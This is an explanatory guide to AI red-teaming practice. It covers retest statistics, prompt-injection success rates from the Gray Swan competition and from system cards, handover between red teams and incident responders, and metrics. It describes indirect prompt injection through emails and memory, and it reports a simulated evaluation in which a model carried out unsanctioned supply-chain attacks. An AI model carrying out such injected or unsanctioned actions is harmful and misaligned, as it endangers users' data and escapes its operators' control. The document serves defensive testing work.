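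Models change often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the developer's tests of the model, came out on 1 September. By 11 November, Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the successor's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) less than eleven weeks apart.

Finally, the red team retests the version that employees now use. The engineer who wrote the fix shouldn't run this test, because people tend to check the cases they already had in mind.

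### What a clean retest proves

If all 300 of a red team's attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 100 successes in 10,000 attempts. This is the 95 per cent upper bound, so any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

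| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 | Over 99% |
| 300 | About 1% | About 100 | 63% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 10 | 10% |

The true success rate of the attack may be far below the upper bound, or zero. Showing that a repair helped takes fewer attempts than showing that the assistant is safe. If the attack still succeeded 15 per cent of the time, as it did originally, 20 attempts in a row would fail only about 4 per cent of the time, so 20 failed attacks in a row are fair evidence that the repair helped. Showing that the success rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failed attacks in a row.

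The calculation assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of the attacks to come. Three hundred runs of one email test only that email. If the red team writes 30 versions and runs each ten times, its 300 results cover only 30 wordings, so up to one wording in ten could still work. The company usually learns more from writing new versions than from repeating old ones.

Attackers learn from each failure, so their attempts are not independent. Suppose the first ten attempts each have a 1 per cent chance of success, and the chance doubles after every ten attempts as the attacker improves. At least one of forty attempts would then succeed about 79 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the chance had stayed at 1 per cent. A retest with a fixed set of emails can't measure this improvement, so the red team should also have time to adapt its attack to the repair.

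The formula can also overestimate the danger, because some systems resist an attack however often it is repeated. Suppose an attack works 20 per cent of the time on half of a company's assistants and never on the rest. The average success rate is 10 per cent, so the formula gives a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts on a randomly chosen assistant, but the real chance is 45 per cent.

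OpenAI added a caution to the GPT-6 Astra card on 9 September that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Results from large tests

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan held what was then the largest public red-teaming competition, with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers among the sponsors. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of these (about 3.4 per cent) made an agent break its rules. The success rate per user session was higher, at 12.7 per cent, presumably because one session could include several attempts.

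Indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. A team with time to write only a few alerts should therefore start with tool calls made after the model reads outside text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in a newer model, which had low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones for attacks through tools and external content.

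The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within ten attempts. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses, and more capable models weren't consistently harder to attack. A company that finds a flaw in one assistant should test its other assistants too, and if it switches to a newer model, it should retest before counting the flaw as fixed.

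The competition showed that people with time and a reason to persist could break every agent they were given. The percentages can't predict how often attacks would succeed against a particular company, because the contestants had prizes to win and immediate feedback on each attempt, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

Newer models resist old attacks much better. For the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks from its competitions across 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and computer use through a graphical interface. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. The last column applies the independence formula to the one-attempt rate, allowing for rounding.

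| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.7–2.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.1–6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 7.9–9.3% |

Opus 5 and Fable 5 held up better over 15 attempts than the formula predicts, as expected if successful attacks clustered in a few scenarios. Most of the successful attacks against Fable 5.1 came in computer use, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent in coding and 0.0 per cent in tool use. A company whose agent clicks through web pages should plan around the computer-use rate, not the average. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of other developers' models, at 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent.

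Attack success rates varied even more widely for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that an attack in one coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. In a graphical interface, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

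The low figures for Fable 5.1 also come from attacks that people wrote against other models. Anthropic says that models contestants attacked directly typically do worse because the attacks are tailored to them, and it leaves those models out of its comparison. An attacker who studied Fable 5.1 would probably achieve a success rate above 1 per cent in 15 attempts. VentureBeat reports that when a Gray Swan tool adapted its attacks to Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, 7.03 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and safeguards reduced that to 2.09 per cent.

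### How the handover fails

Many red-team reports end as slides, with nobody assigned to act on the findings. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) warns that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company can avoid some of this by putting each finding into the ticket system it uses for incidents. The ticket should stay open until a retest shows that the problem is fixed or a named manager accepts the risk in writing.

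Testers may also examine a version of the product that nobody uses. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that attacks on a model alone may not work on a product built on it, and that testers who ignore the surrounding filters and databases will probably miss important flaws. In the sales example, a test copy that asked for approval before sending mail could have hidden the leak. An engineer should compare the settings of the test and live versions on the day of the test and attach the differences to the record.

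Red-team results, even from a careful developer, may describe a different configuration from the one a customer runs. Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without the prompt-injection safeguards in Anthropic's products, but with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which handled about half of the coding runs. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled, so the switch made little difference to the results. But in an investigation, an analyst who assumed that Fable 5.1 had written every answer could try to reproduce an attack on the wrong model.

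An engineer who has all 30 of the red team's emails can make them all fail without making the assistant safer, for example by filtering phrases they share. The red team can catch this by giving the engineer 20 and keeping ten for the retest. If the 20 now fail but several of the other ten still work, the engineer has fitted the repair to the examples. The next retest needs ten new emails, because the engineer will have seen the old ones.

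In some companies, the red team and the responders never meet. Red teams have good reason to keep a test secret beforehand, since a monitoring team that knows the date will watch more closely than usual. One manager should still know, in case the responders shut down a service or call the police. Within a few days of the test, the two teams should go through the timeline together, and for each attempt the analyst should ask which log could have revealed it. If the sales company's analyst had received only a written summary, perhaps nobody would have noticed that the twelfth leak got past the alert.

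### Turning incidents into tests

The red team should also create new tests from real incidents. CoSAI advises holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident and giving every resulting action an owner and a deadline. One of those actions can be to add a test. Reports from outside researchers can also lead to new tests.

After the hostile email to 400 mailboxes, for example, the company could test the email on every assistant it runs, using invented customer records and its own server in place of the attacker's. Some of the tests should start with the email's text already saved in the assistant's memory, since two sessions were exposed that way.

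The UK AI Security Institute built tests from incidents such as the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests. These incidents involved no prompt injection, but the method is the same for incidents that do. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes similar evaluations of the model before its release. Language models simulated everything GPT-6 Astra could attack, so nobody outside the test was at risk. The model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

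The institute turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity to measure what the model would attempt. A responder would need a second run with the classifiers on to find out how much they stop and whether they alert anyone.

A developer that trains a model on an incident can no longer use that incident as an unseen test. In September, OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra card, clarifying which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to the training and to the break-in at Hugging Face. Deployers rarely train models, but they have the same problem if they write a filter from an incident's logs and then test it on those logs.

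### Measuring the handover

CoSAI advises organisations to measure their response against defined objectives, but leaves them to choose the objectives. Three measures cover most of the steps between a red-team finding and a better response, and a company can compare its results on each with those from earlier quarters.

**Time from finding to detection rule** should run from when the red team confirms the finding until the alert is running on live logs and has caught a replay of the attack. Findings still waiting for an alert have to count too. If eight of ten findings got an alert within five days and the other two have waited 60, an average of the finished ones will be five days or less and leave out the two that matter most. A manager should ask for the median, the number still open and the age of the oldest. Some findings may not suit an alert, for example if the log lacks a necessary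 field. The time to add that field then belongs in the total.

**Share of findings retested.** If the red team has retested 14 of 20 findings, the share is 70 per cent. Only retests on the deployed version should count, and the company should report the number of attempts in each. An unrepaired flaw that can be exploited in 15 per cent of attempts would go undetected in about one in five retests of ten attempts each. A team under pressure to reach 100 per cent could do so with retests that small.

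The **share of red-team attacks the monitoring team noticed** should include only attacks for which the team opened a ticket before anyone told it about the test. The 80 emails in the sales example should count as one attack, because counting them separately could let a single test dominate the figure. Logs from the test copy also have to reach the monitoring system, or the team can't notice the attacks.

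The share of attacks the team notices is unreliable when the number of attacks is small. If the team notices 5 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 47 per cent, so a rise to 7 of 20 in the next quarter is weak evidence of improvement. The team can also raise the share by setting alerts for almost everything. The company should therefore also report the number of false alarms and how long the team took to notice each attack.
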